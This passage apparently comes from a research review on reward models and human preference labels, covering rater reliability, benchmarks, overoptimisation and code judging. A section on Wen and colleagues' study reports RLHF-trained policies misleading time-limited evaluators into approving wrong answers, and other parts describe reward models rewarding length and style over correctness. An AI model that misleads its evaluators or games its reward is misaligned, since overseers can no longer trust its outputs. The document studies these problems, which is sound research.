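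These figures describe the labels that remained after filtering. Three to five people rated each pair on a scale from −3, for a much better first response, to 3, for a much better second response. Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings closest to one another, and dropped the pair if even those three were more than two points apart. If five people give −2, −2, 1, 2 and 2, the filter keeps 1, 2 and 2 and removes the two raters who clearly preferred the first response. The dataset then shows three raters in near agreement that the second response is better.

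Such a filter may well improve the training data, since it removes careless votes and pairs that nobody can rank. But it also raises agreement by construction, so the 0.89 isn't comparable with the 0.43 for research reports, and it isn't evidence that specialists judge better than other people. To test that, Wang and colleagues would have needed to give both groups the same pairs and check both against gold labels.

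### Raters who disagree with themselves

Some disagreement between raters arises because individual raters do not always give the same answer twice. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), annotators answered some questions a second time and repeated their first answer 82% of the time. They agreed with themselves only slightly more than with one another, scoring 0.69 and 0.59 on a kappa scale that gives partial credit for near misses.

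In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many labels don't record a preference. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion on, and that small changes in wording can change their answers. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in two datasets with ratings on 100-point scales. People rated chatbots' replies in PRISM and the harmfulness of requests in PluriHarms.

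One study used a language model to find pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated. A gap of 15 points or more between the two ratings counted as inconsistent. By this measure, people were inconsistent on 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms.

Both figures include some differences in ratings that a consistent person could produce. The chatbot's two replies were identical in only 65 of PRISM's 136 inconsistent pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues judged one request more harmful than the other in four of PluriHarms' seven pairs of similar requests. On the three pairs they considered equivalent, ratings differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time and by more than 30 points 17% of the time. Some differences are hard to excuse, such as when one person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

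The paper's most striking result is that removing inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This result uses a different measure of inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm, and calculated how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They then divided by the variation they would expect if they had picked prompts at random from everything that person rated:

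inconsistency ratio = variance within a theme / expected variance in a random group

A ratio near 1 means that knowing the theme does not help predict the person's ratings. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote, counting a rating above 50 as harmful. They compared the results for all raters, for only those below the median ratio, and for only those above it. The more consistent half also rated requests 13 points more harmful on average, so removing the other half made the verdicts stricter.

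However, careful raters can score badly on this ratio. Suppose one theme contains five requests about privacy, from trivial to serious. A rater who gives all five a 90 has a ratio of zero. Another who gives them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 may have a ratio near 1 and count as inconsistent, even though the second rater may have read the requests more carefully. The dataset also has no gold labels to show whether the changed verdicts were better or worse. According to the appendix, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when only the more consistent raters voted and on 11 when only the less consistent ones did. The 18.6% may combine the two, in which case removing only the inconsistent raters changed fewer verdicts than that figure suggests.

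The result shows that the choice of raters can decide the label, at least with five votes per prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters this way would improve a reward model. They also studied ratings rather than comparisons, and a person whose scores drift from day to day might still choose reliably between two replies seen side by side.

Wu tested raters' comparisons with a method that psychologists first used with photographs of faces. Raters chose the better of two replies, then explained their choice on a new page. Four times per rater, that page presented the rejected reply as the one they had chosen. Raters failed to notice in 91% of the 200 trials, and many wrote a justification for the reply they had rejected. Written explanations are therefore weak evidence that a rater had a good reason for a choice, although the original choices may still have been sound,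 because the swap came afterwards.

Wu also measured how much wrong labels harm a reward model by training models on HH-RLHF with some of the labels flipped at random. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered the usual accuracy score by only 0.9 percentage points, and the smaller of two models still scored above 61% with 30% flipped. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected replies shrank much faster. It halved when 16% of the labels were flipped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

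Flipping labels also hurt best-of-n. As Wu flipped more labels, the replies the reward model picked improved less, and with half the labels flipped they were no better than random picks. Yet the reward model's own scores for its picks kept rising with n. Flipping labels on the closest pairs, where raters are least reliable, did far more harm than flipping the same number on clear ones. Wu judged quality with a reward model trained on the unflipped labels, which already contain errors, so the experiment measures only the effect of additional errors.

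### Approval without correctness

To find out whether raters are right, researchers need tasks with gold labels. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used two such tasks and measured how well people judged a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning. (Wen later led the work on ICM.) They separate three rewards:

- The oracle reward is whether the answer is correct.
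- The human reward is whether a person with limited time judges it correct.
- The training reward is a cheap automatic substitute for the human reward, and the only one of the three that the policy trains on.

One task was to answer questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The policy chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The gold label was the answer chosen by three to five people with no time limit. The other task was to write programs. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem, an average of 34 per problem.

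For the questions, Wen and colleagues trained a task-specific reward model on people's judgements of arguments about such passages, and a general one on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for programming, so the programming result involves no preference labels. Instead, the policy earned a reward for any program that passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

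The researchers hired 35 freelancers with experience of reading tasks to judge the answers to the questions, gave them the passage, and allowed three minutes per answer. To judge the programs, they hired ten students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run the code. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts. In the table, a false positive is a wrong answer that the evaluator judged correct. All figures are percentages, except the rise in approval, which is in percentage points.

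| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Error rate, before and after | False positives, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9, 58.5 | 41.0, 65.1 |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8, 48.2 | 46.7, 70.2 |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3, 45.7 | 29.6, 47.9 |

After training, evaluators approved more of the policies' answers, although the answers were hardly more correct. On programs, the error rate rose by almost exactly as much as approval did, as it would if nearly all the additional approvals were mistakes. With the task-specific reward model, the error rate rose by much more than approval, so evaluators must also have rejected more correct answers, and more than half of their judgments were wrong.

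Error rates rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of evaluators in the three experiments, in the order of the table, so a few careless people didn't cause the increase. Evaluators also spent as long on the later answers as on the earlier ones, or slightly longer.

In the programming task, the evaluators' verdicts had a correlation of 0.49 with the gold labels and 0.63 with one another's. If their errors had been independent, the correlation between two evaluators would have been only 0.24 (0.49 × 0.49). Most of the correlation between evaluators therefore came from shared errors, which a majority vote among more raters would have preserved.

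### Repeating the experiment with the whole story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this work and found a problem in its code. The code cut each passage to its first few hundred tokens to fit the model's memory, and the reward models received no passage. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and it judged that the shortened passages lacked enough text to answer 86% to 88% of the questions.

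Under these conditions, the policy could rarely work out the right answer, and the reward model could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so the policy could earn a higher reward only by arguing more persuasively. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the policy gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. Wen and colleagues had presented their setup as standard practice. They responded to the criticism by saying that limited information was part of the design, since real raters can't read everything either.

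Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passage. They also replaced the original policy, a Llama 2 model, with Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering, but they kept the general reward model. Accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup it had stayed near 50%. A policy that could find the right answer became more accurate under a reward learned from ordinary preferences.

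To isolate the effect of the missing text, Chandna and colleagues cut the passages again and kept the other changes. Accuracy fell back to near chance, so the improvement required the full passage. But the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell, did not return, so it had depended on more than the missing text. The newer model or the reasoning must have removed it, but they didn't test which.

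Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the study's three experiments, the one with questions and the general reward model, and did not repeat the human evaluation. They found that the code had also cut about a third of the programming problems and limited the length of the programs, but they did not rerun that training. It is therefore in doubt whether the rise in errors from 31.3% to 45.7% would occur under ordinary training, though nobody has shown that it would disappear.

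The measurements of human judgment are better supported than the explanation for them. When judging the untrained policy's answers, evaluators were wrong on 41% to 43% of questions, each of which had only two options. Missing text can't explain these errors, because the evaluators had the whole passage. The gold labels also came from ordinary readers, but those readers had no time limit, so time may have mattered more than expertise on this task.

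People did also approve more answers from a trained policy that was no more accurate. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead. But the study no longer supports the claim that this happens by default when the policy has the information it needs to be right.

### Help for raters

An AI system could help raters who lack time or knowledge. Wen and colleagues list several methods researchers had tried by 2024, in which a model breaks a task into smaller parts, writes tests for a program, criticises an answer, or debates another model in front of the rater. The best-known work on criticism is *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, published by OpenAI in 2024. McAleese and colleagues trained a model to point out errors in code and found that it helped catch bugs in code written by language models. Wen and colleagues object that most studies of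 AI assistance had not tested their methods on subtle, misleading errors, the kind raters most need help with.

Many developers still keep AI out of the rating process. Wang and colleagues encouraged their raters to check facts online but barred them from using language models. One reason for such a rule is that a rating copied from a model's output provides no information beyond that output.

More recent work has mostly tested models as replacements for raters. On GDPval, an automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. *MKA* reports higher agreement, 96.2% for its automated grader and 99.8% among people, but the grader disagreed with people about 19 times as often as people disagreed with one another (3.8% of criteria against 0.2%). A flawed grader is harder to detect when experts often disagree with one another, as they did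 on GDPval.

Using several models doesn't necessarily help, because they may share errors. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, asked language models whether summaries were faithful to the source articles. Two of the strongest, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed with each other 89% of the time, but all the models tested matched the human label only 70% to 74% of the time. People agreed with one another on 73% of these judgements, so the human labels were unreliable too. Still, the models' agreement with each other isn't evidence that they were right when they disagreed with people.

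People who review a model's verdict may also be too ready to accept it. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), graders wrote their own marking scheme for each business case and scored the answer before seeing a language model's scheme and score. Only 40% of the automated scores were within ten percentage points of the grader's own, yet graders found 96% of the automated grading acceptable or mainly acceptable. Two graders' scores were within ten points of each other only 46.7% of the time, so graders may have recognised that several scores were defensible. Or they may have deferred to the score they were shown, much as Wu's raters defended replies they hadn't chosen.

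Because these graders gave their own verdicts before seeing the automated score, the study recorded their disagreement with the model. If they had seen the score first, it would have recorded the 96% approval but not the disagreement. A developer who gives raters AI assistance can likewise collect one verdict before showing the model's opinion and another afterwards. Gold labels on a sample of cases would then show whether the raters who changed their minds had moved towards the right answer.

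## Tests of reward models on unfamiliar tasks and responses

Researchers can test a reward model by giving it a prompt and two outputs that it didn't see in training, one of them known to be better, and checking which it scores higher. Accuracy is the share of pairs it ranks correctly. Random scoring would give 50%, or 25% if the model has to pick the best of four outputs.

A reward model's accuracy at picking the better of two outputs means little unless we know how the outputs differ. Test writers have often taken the better output from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model. Strong models also tend to write longer and tidier answers, so a reward model could pass such a test by recognising their style.

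### What RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 hold constant

To remove that clue, *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses the same model, GPT-4o, to write both the right and the wrong answer in most pairs. It presents every answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Comparing each version of the right answer with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per question. The styles match in three of these, the right answer is more elaborate in another three, and the wrong answer is more elaborate in the remaining three.

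In one example, about Schrödinger's cat, a reward model gave a correct sentence about quantum superposition a score of 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence false but only lowered its score to 4.47. A longer version of the false sentence scored 4.66. By the Bradley-Terry formula, these scores give the short false sentence about a 50% chance of being preferred to the true one, and the longer false sentence a 54% chance.

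The table shows accuracy in percent for three of the nearly 40 models that Liu and colleagues tested.

| Reward model | Right answer more elaborate | Same style | Wrong answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward (8 billion parameters) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Nemotron-Reward (340 billion) | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| SOLAR (10.7 billion) | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |

Skywork-Reward had the highest overall average accuracy, 70.1%, but did worse than random guessing when the wrong answer looked better. In these cases, its accuracy fell to 28.4% on mathematics and 30.7% on code. SOLAR, a chat model used as a judge, had the opposite bias and did best when the wrong answer was more elaborate.

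These results date from October 2024, and scores have since risen. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *RIGHTDIFF* that their own model averaged 76.1%, the highest in their comparison, though they left out the newest Skywork models.

About 70% of the 1,865 prompts in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) are previously unreleased questions from real chatbot users, so developers are less likely to have trained on them. In most of the test, the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four. The correct answers are determined by automatic checks, manual checks and agreement between language models, not by raters' preferences. A separate part uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. It tests whether the reward model scores every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one right answer over another,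 such as red over green.

As of April 2026, Skywork-Reward-V2, another model with eight billion parameters, had the best average score, 84.1%. It scored over 96% on safety and on staying on topic, 77.6% on mathematics, and 66.3% on following exact instructions such as avoiding the letter "u". Reward models score about 20 points lower on this benchmark than on the original RewardBench. Malik and colleagues also found that the two sets of scores matched less closely for other developers' models than for their own, which may mean that developers had tuned their models to the older test.

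### New prompts and new kinds of output

Although direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model, it still produces one as a by-product. In the RLHF objective, the best possible policy takes the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by exp(r/β), and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Rearranging this gives the reward that the trained policy implies:

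r(x, y) = β · ln[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt

Comparing two replies to the same prompt cancels the last term. Suppose training doubles the probability of the reply that gives 12.5 ml and halves the probability of the one that gives 15 ml. With β at 0.1, the first reply's implicit reward is higher by 0.1 × ln 4, or 0.14. The implicit reward is therefore high for replies that training has made more likely.

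Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared implicit rewards with ordinary, explicit reward models in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They used three pretrained models with two to seven billion parameters, trained each on one of three preference datasets, and tested it on that dataset and five others. On new pairs from the same dataset, the two kinds did about equally well, and the explicit model was ahead in 52% of experiments. On the other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in over 90% of experiments, and the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and at most 7% lower.

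Those datasets differ in both their prompts and their outputs, so Lin and colleagues tested each difference separately. To test new prompts, they trained the models on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles. To test new outputs, they kept the prompts and had a different language model write the answers. The explicit model did better in both tests.

The difference also affected training. When the two kinds of reward model labelled new outputs for further rounds of DPO, the policy's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit model and to 11.1% with the implicit one. This fits the maze argument of Swamy and colleagues, in which rules for judging a route are easier to learn than the route itself, because an implicit reward model has to represent judgements as a policy.

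On RM-Bench, by contrast, implicit rewards were more accurate than explicit ones by nearly four points on average when Liu and colleagues compared them after training on the same four datasets. The implicit rewards fell behind when the researchers used only the trained policy's probabilities and ignored the starting model's. On RMGAP, a more recent benchmark, the explicit kind again did better, scoring 62.7% against 55.4% for an implicit model from the same family. Which kind is more accurate may therefore depend on the test, and none of the three comparisons used models larger than 13 billion parameters.

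### New domains

If labels exist in one domain but not in another, a developer could try to make the reward model ignore the differences between them. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury (2025) do this using labelled comparisons from the first domain and unlabelled text from the second.

The DIAL method adds two small output layers to a language model. One is the usual reward layer, which learns from the labelled comparisons. The other is a critic, which is trained to give different scores to texts from the two domains. Training alternates between improving the critic and changing the language model's internal representation of the texts so that the critic can no longer separate the domains. The reward layer then has to rely on features that the domains share.

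The method is based on an upper limit on the error in the target domain:

target error ≤ source error + (K / 2) · W

where W is the Wasserstein distance between the domains, roughly the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, and K limits how sharply the reward can change between similar texts. Training tries to reduce both terms. The bound assumes that the same standard of quality applies in both domains. If users want brevity from a summary and thoroughness from legal advice, making the two kinds of text look alike would not help.

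Wu and Choudhury tested the method on four kinds of transfer with a two-billion-parameter model:

- From English to Korean, Thai and Chinese, using translated Reddit questions and answers.
- From formally rewritten Reddit answers to the originals, with their slang and mistakes.
- From ten labelled safety comparisons to a large unlabelled set of the same kind.
- From short fragments of arguments to complete student essays.

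In the table, the first three rows give accuracy, and the last gives the rank correlation between the reward model's scores and the essays' marks. The "text loss" column gives results for a simpler remedy, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2024 under the name "regularising hidden states". It trains the reward model to keep predicting the text of the chosen answers, so that its internal representation stays close to the one it learned in pretraining.

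| Transfer | Source labels only | With text loss | DIAL | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Clean to noisy | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Ten examples to full set | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Fragments to essays | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

DIAL did as well as training on labels in the target language, but those labels raised accuracy only from 0.62 to 0.66. The third test involved no change of domain. The fourth comes closest to replacing expert judgement on harder work, and there DIAL closed only about a seventh of the gap to a model trained on marked essays. The text loss did slightly better, although it had lowered accuracy in the other three tests. Wu and Choudhury ran the text loss themselves as a baseline, and its inventors might have tuned it differently.

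### Other people's preferences

An ordinary reward model scores an answer using only the prompt and the answer itself. If two people send the same prompt, but one wants a single line and the other wants a full explanation, the model must give any particular answer the same score for both. Its scores can reflect what a person wants only when the prompt reveals it.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models adapt when the prompt reveals what kind of answer the user wants. For each of 1,097 questions, language models wrote four answers that differed in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure, then wrote a prompt to suit each answer. For a question asking for a definition of armed robbery, a terse, formal answer goes with a request for a precise legal definition, and a chatty one goes with a request to explain the crime at a safety workshop for teenagers. Each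 prompt also has two paraphrases.

Qwen3-235B, a large general-purpose model that Zhou and Li prompted to rank the answers, did best of the 24 models and scoring methods. It chose the intended answer from the four 49.27% of the time, about twice the rate of chance. A Skywork reward model with eight billion parameters, about a thirtieth of the size, chose it 49.16% of the time. The Skywork model was also more consistent, ranking the four answers in the same order for all three wordings of a prompt 58% of the time, compared with 16% for Qwen3-235B.

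Ordinary and implicit reward models scored lowest on mathematics and code, whereas general-purpose models used as judges scored lowest on writing. The researchers had checked that the mathematics and code answers were correct, so the answers differed only in style. A reward model that rated answers by correctness would therefore have had little basis for preferring one to another.

Language models wrote both the prompts and the answers in this test, and no users supplied the preferences. People checked only a fifth of the questions. Because each prompt describes the requested style, this is closer to a test of following style instructions than of learning what a group of people likes. Like InstructGPT's test on new raters, it doesn't show whether contractors' labels suit anxious parents.

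### What reward models learn in place of quality

Length was the first shortcut that researchers studied closely. In work first released in 2023, Singhal and colleagues found that much of the apparent benefit of RLHF came from longer answers, and that rewarding length alone could reproduce most of that benefit. Stiennon and colleagues had already found that their reward model favoured long summaries more than people did.

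An accuracy score can't show whether a reward model has learned a general rule or memorised its training pairs. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, separated the two by training the same one-billion-parameter model on 25 different subsets of a dataset. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets and absent from the other five. Their measure is

memorisation = average probability of the right choice when the pair was in training − the same average when it was not

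If reward models trained on a pair give the chosen answer a 90% chance of being preferred, and models trained without that pair give it a 60% chance, the pair scores 0.3. If the figures are 95% and 93%, the pair scores only 0.02, because the rules learned from other pairs already predict the choice.

The researchers then described every pair by features such as length, politeness, emotion and refusal, and by information about the rater and the model that wrote each answer. They trained a small network to predict the memorisation score from these features and measured how much each feature contributed to the prediction.

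In PRISM, a dataset of answers from 21 chatbots, the best predictor of which answer a rater preferred was which chatbot had written each one. The reward models were not given the chatbots' names but could distinguish their styles. On unseen pairs, they tended to score answers from generally popular chatbots higher, and did badly when a rater had preferred an answer from a less popular one. They could fit such exceptions in the training data only by memorising them.

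Judging an answer by which chatbot wrote it works fairly well on average, since some chatbots are better than others, but it fails when a good chatbot makes a mistake. An ordinary held-out test wouldn't expose this problem if its answers came from the same 21 chatbots, because the shortcut would work there too. Verhoeven and colleagues therefore recommend tests that hold out whole groups of users, or all the answers from certain chatbots.

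In the second dataset, Community, all the answers to a prompt came from a single model, so the reward models could not use authorship to predict preferences. They did much worse on unseen pairs from people with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these people had joined in the second recruitment wave, and the researchers found no difference in their English or choice of topics. The researchers conclude that the reward models had memorised a by-product of how the data were collected. But education and recruitment wave overlap almost completely in this dataset, so these people may simply have had different preferences.

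Length and compliance showed a similar pattern in both datasets. The reward models generally gave higher scores to longer answers and to answers that did what the user asked, so they had to memorise cases where a rater had chosen a brief answer or a refusal. They also memorised most strongly the pairs in which raters had greatly preferred one answer, even though such pairs are easy to judge and a model gains more from learning a general rule for them. Verhoeven and colleagues suspect that the Bradley-Terry loss is the cause, because it keeps falling as the gap between the two scores on an easy pair widens.

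These results are all correlational. The features explained between a third and two fifths of the variation in memorisation. The estimates are noisy because each pair had just five held-out runs. A smaller set of runs with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

### Separating substance from style

If a single score mixes accuracy with verbosity, a developer could train the reward model to score each separately, as Nemotron-Reward does. Liu and colleagues checked whether Nemotron-Reward's correctness score separated right answers from wrong ones regardless of length. It did for safety questions, where one answer refused a harmful request and the other complied, but in mathematics and code the scores of right and wrong answers overlapped heavily.

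Another remedy is to have the reward model write out its reasons before it judges. Chen and colleagues' version, RightDiff, lists the differences between two answers and marks each as material or immaterial. For the two replies about the syrup, the difference in dose would be material and the kind opening immaterial. RightDiff then turns the material differences into criteria, assesses both answers on each criterion, and chooses the better one.

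The reasons could easily be a show. A model trained only to name the right winner might pick the longer answer and then invent a criterion that justifies the choice. Chen and colleagues therefore compare its reasons with a list of reference reasons, written by a much larger model and kept only where that model's verdict matched the original preference label. During reinforcement learning, the reward is

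reward = (1 if the winner is right, otherwise 0) × share of the reference reasons matched

The model gets credit only if its verdict is correct and at least one of its reasons matches a reason in the reference list. To stop the model from listing every difference it can think of, the scoring counts no more reasons than the reference list contains, and each can match only one reference reason.

The table shows the effect on an eight-billion-parameter model. The last column gives the percentage of cases where the model reached the right verdict without the reference reasons.

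| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Right for the wrong reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 84.2 | 73.5 | 11.5 |
| Then rewarded for the verdict only | 85.4 | 71.8 | 21.6 |
| Then rewarded for verdict and reasons | 86.1 | 76.1 | 5.1 |

Rewarding only the verdict improved accuracy on the older benchmark but reduced it on the one that controls for style, as we would expect if the model had learned a shortcut. The fall from 21.6% to 5.1% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the full method was trained on the match that this column measures. The 4.3-point gain on RM-Bench doesn't have that problem.

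Of the models compared, RightDiff scored highest overall on RM-Bench and on the average of the two benchmarks, but not on RewardBench. ArmoRM, an older reward model that gives a score without reasons, reached 90.4% on RewardBench. Writing out reasons also takes more computation than returning a number. When Chen and colleagues used RightDiff to choose training pairs for DPO, the resulting policy won 42.5% of comparisons on a chat benchmark that corrects for length, against 41.5% for a policy trained with an earlier Skywork reward model.

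### Larger models and more data

Larger reward models usually rank answers better, presumably because they start from language models that have learned more. On RewardBench 2, two reward models that Malik and colleagues trained from Llama 3.1 scored 72.8% with eight billion parameters and 76.1% with 70 billion. The choice of starting model can matter more than size. Reward models built on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, which is strong in mathematics, beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama reward models on mathematical questions.

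Better data can also make up for a model's small size. The first Skywork reward model built on the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 73.1% on the same benchmark. The second scored 84.1%, after its developers greatly expanded and filtered their preference data.

*WorldPM* (2025), a study from the team behind Qwen, varied model size and the amount of training data together. Its models had between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters and trained on up to 15 million preference pairs from public forums. On tests with objective answers, the larger models improved in ways that the small ones did not. Accuracy at spotting deliberately misleading answers rose steadily with both size and data. Subjective tests, which measure agreement with the preferences of a few people or models, showed no such trend. Wen and colleagues' poems about the sun suggest that this is because a larger model's extra information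 about the world does not show which of two poems a particular person will like.

### Accuracy under optimisation

A held-out test uses a fixed set of answers, whereas training pushes a policy towards answers that score highly, including any that the reward model overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton designed the classic experiment on this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Measuring true quality throughout training would have required people to judge a huge number of outputs, so the researchers treated a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters as the truth. They used it to label pairs of outputs and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then optimised against a proxy and recorded both the proxy score and the gold score.

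The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and fell. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed simple curves. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the one it started from, then

best-of-n: gold score = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (α − β · ln d)

α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. This β is unrelated to the penalty weight in the RLHF objective. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of samples.

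With α at 1 and β at 0.25, choosing the best of about six samples gives a d of 1 and a gold score of 0.75. The gold score peaks at 1.0 with about 150 samples, where d is 2. With about 22,000 samples, d is 3 and the gold score has fallen to 0.75, although the proxy score is the highest of the three.

The gold score rose further before falling when the proxy was larger or trained on more labels. The KL penalty did not raise the gold score attainable at a given distance from the starting policy, so in this setting it worked much like stopping training early. The experiment measures how far a small reward model departs from a larger one, so it would not reveal an error that both share, such as overrating long answers.

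Later researchers tried scoring outputs with several reward models at once, so that a policy would have to exploit errors in all of them to score well. Coste and colleagues (2023) reported that this helped limit overoptimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that it reduced the problem without eliminating it, because the reward models in a group often made the same mistakes.

### Why the most accurate reward model may not be the best for training

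Benchmark accuracy is a good guide to how well a reward model performs in best-of-n sampling when n is small. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each question in seven sets of tasks, including mathematics, code and general knowledge. The correlation between a model's score on RewardBench 2 and the quality of its choices was 0.87.

They found no such relationship in reinforcement learning. They trained the same policy with 17 reward models, using PPO, a standard algorithm. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models that scored very low on the benchmark produced worse policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8% to 68.5% all raised that average to about 60. Several of the most accurate reward models produced worse policies than these. Those reward models had been built on a different model from the policy or trained on different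 kinds of prompts. For each reward model, they reported the best checkpoint from several runs, so the figures exclude any later decline from overoptimisation.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason why accuracy is not enough. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on how much the scores differ. If the policy's likely answers all receive nearly the same score, training changes the policy little. The paper measures this spread by reward variance, which is the average squared distance between an answer's score and the mean score for that prompt, taken over the answers the policy would write.

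Suppose a policy is equally likely to write three replies about paracetamol: the right dose with a warning, the right dose alone, and a wrong dose. One reward model scores them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, which is the correct order. It gives very low scores only to gibberish, which this policy never writes. Another reward model scores them 0.8, 0 and 0.2, which ranks the wrong dose above the right dose alone. The variance of the first model's scores is about 0.00007, and that of the second's is about 0.116, over 1,700 times as much.

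Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to improve the policy by a given amount is at least proportional to

variance^(−1/3)

With these numbers, the minimum time is about 12 times as long for the perfectly accurate model as for the second model. The second model ranks one pair wrongly, but it scores the best reply clearly higher than the others, so training against it would improve the policy quickly.

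They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be slower, by any factor, than training with an almost wholly inaccurate one. Like the theorems about comparisons, this result shows that such reward models exist, but not how often they occur. The proof assumes a simplified policy in which every answer has its own adjustable probability. In experiments with language models of up to eight billion parameters, though, a learned reward model with higher variance sometimes trained a better policy than the true reward did.

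Variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, because it is calculated only over answers that the policy would write. The same reward model can therefore train one policy well and another poorly. This could help explain why a mismatch between the two did so much harm in Malik and colleagues' experiment, though they didn't measure variance.

Benchmark rankings are an even weaker guide when the aim is to suit individual users. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares how well three benchmarks of personal preferences predict which reward models work best in use. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relationship, its own benchmark scored 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO, while the other two stayed below 0.15.

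Malik and colleagues suggest that developers doing reinforcement learning take the training recipe of the reward model at the top of a leaderboard and apply it to a model from the same family as the policy. They advise against downloading the top reward model and using it directly.

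## Coding studies, where running the program checks the judgement

Researchers can check a reward model's choice between two programs by running both to see which one works, whereas for two essays they need a person or another model to judge. Code can therefore provide gold labels that don't depend on raters' opinions. But running a program doesn't show how easy it is to read or change, so someone still has to judge that.

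### What tests settle and what they leave open

Suppose a developer wants a function that converts a child's weight into a dose of the paracetamol syrup, at 15 mg per kilogram and 120 mg in every 5 ml. Two tests check that 20 kg gives 12.5 ml and that 8 kg gives 5 ml. Three models submit these programs:

```python
# Program A
MG_PER_KG = 15
MG_PER_ML = 120 / 5

def dose_ml(weight_kg):
    return weight_kg * MG_PER_KG / MG_PER_ML

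# Program B
def dose_ml(w):
    return w * 0.625

# Program C
def dose_ml(weight_kg):
    """Return one dose of syrup in millilitres."""
    dose_mg = weight_kg * 15
    mg_per_spoonful = 120
    return dose_mg / mg_per_spoonful
```

A and B pass both tests and do the same calculation. If the pharmacy switches to a stronger syrup, a programmer can see at once which number to change in A, but has to work out where 0.625 came from in B. C has clear names and a helpful comment, but it returns the number of 5 ml spoonfuls, so a 20 kg child gets 2.5 ml. A rater in a hurry might well prefer C to B, although C fails both tests.

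Passing the tests doesn't prove that a program is right, either. A program that stored only the two expected answers would pass. A and B would both give a 100 kg adult 62.5 ml, or 1,500 mg, which is above the usual single-dose limit of 1,000 mg. That is a fault only if the developer expected the function to be used for adults.

*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) notes that running tests may require preparing a separate environment for each program, and that the results can be too coarse to separate one attempt from another. A model that only reads the code takes less work to use, but may score the code on its style instead of what it does.

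### How accurately developers compare programs

*Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) measured how well developers judge code by reading and trying it. Eighteen developers, nearly all with more than two years' experience, compared pairs of programs. In 660 pairs, one program was correct and the other had failed a test. In 352, one needed fewer processor instructions than the other. In 207, one had a security flaw that an automatic analyser had detected.

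Three developers judged each pair, and the researchers took the majority verdict. An undecided verdict counted as half right. The table's last column, calculated from the other two, leaves out undecided pairs. All figures are percentages.

| Question | Accuracy | Undecided | Accuracy when decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which program is correct? | 84.9 | 18.8 | 93 |
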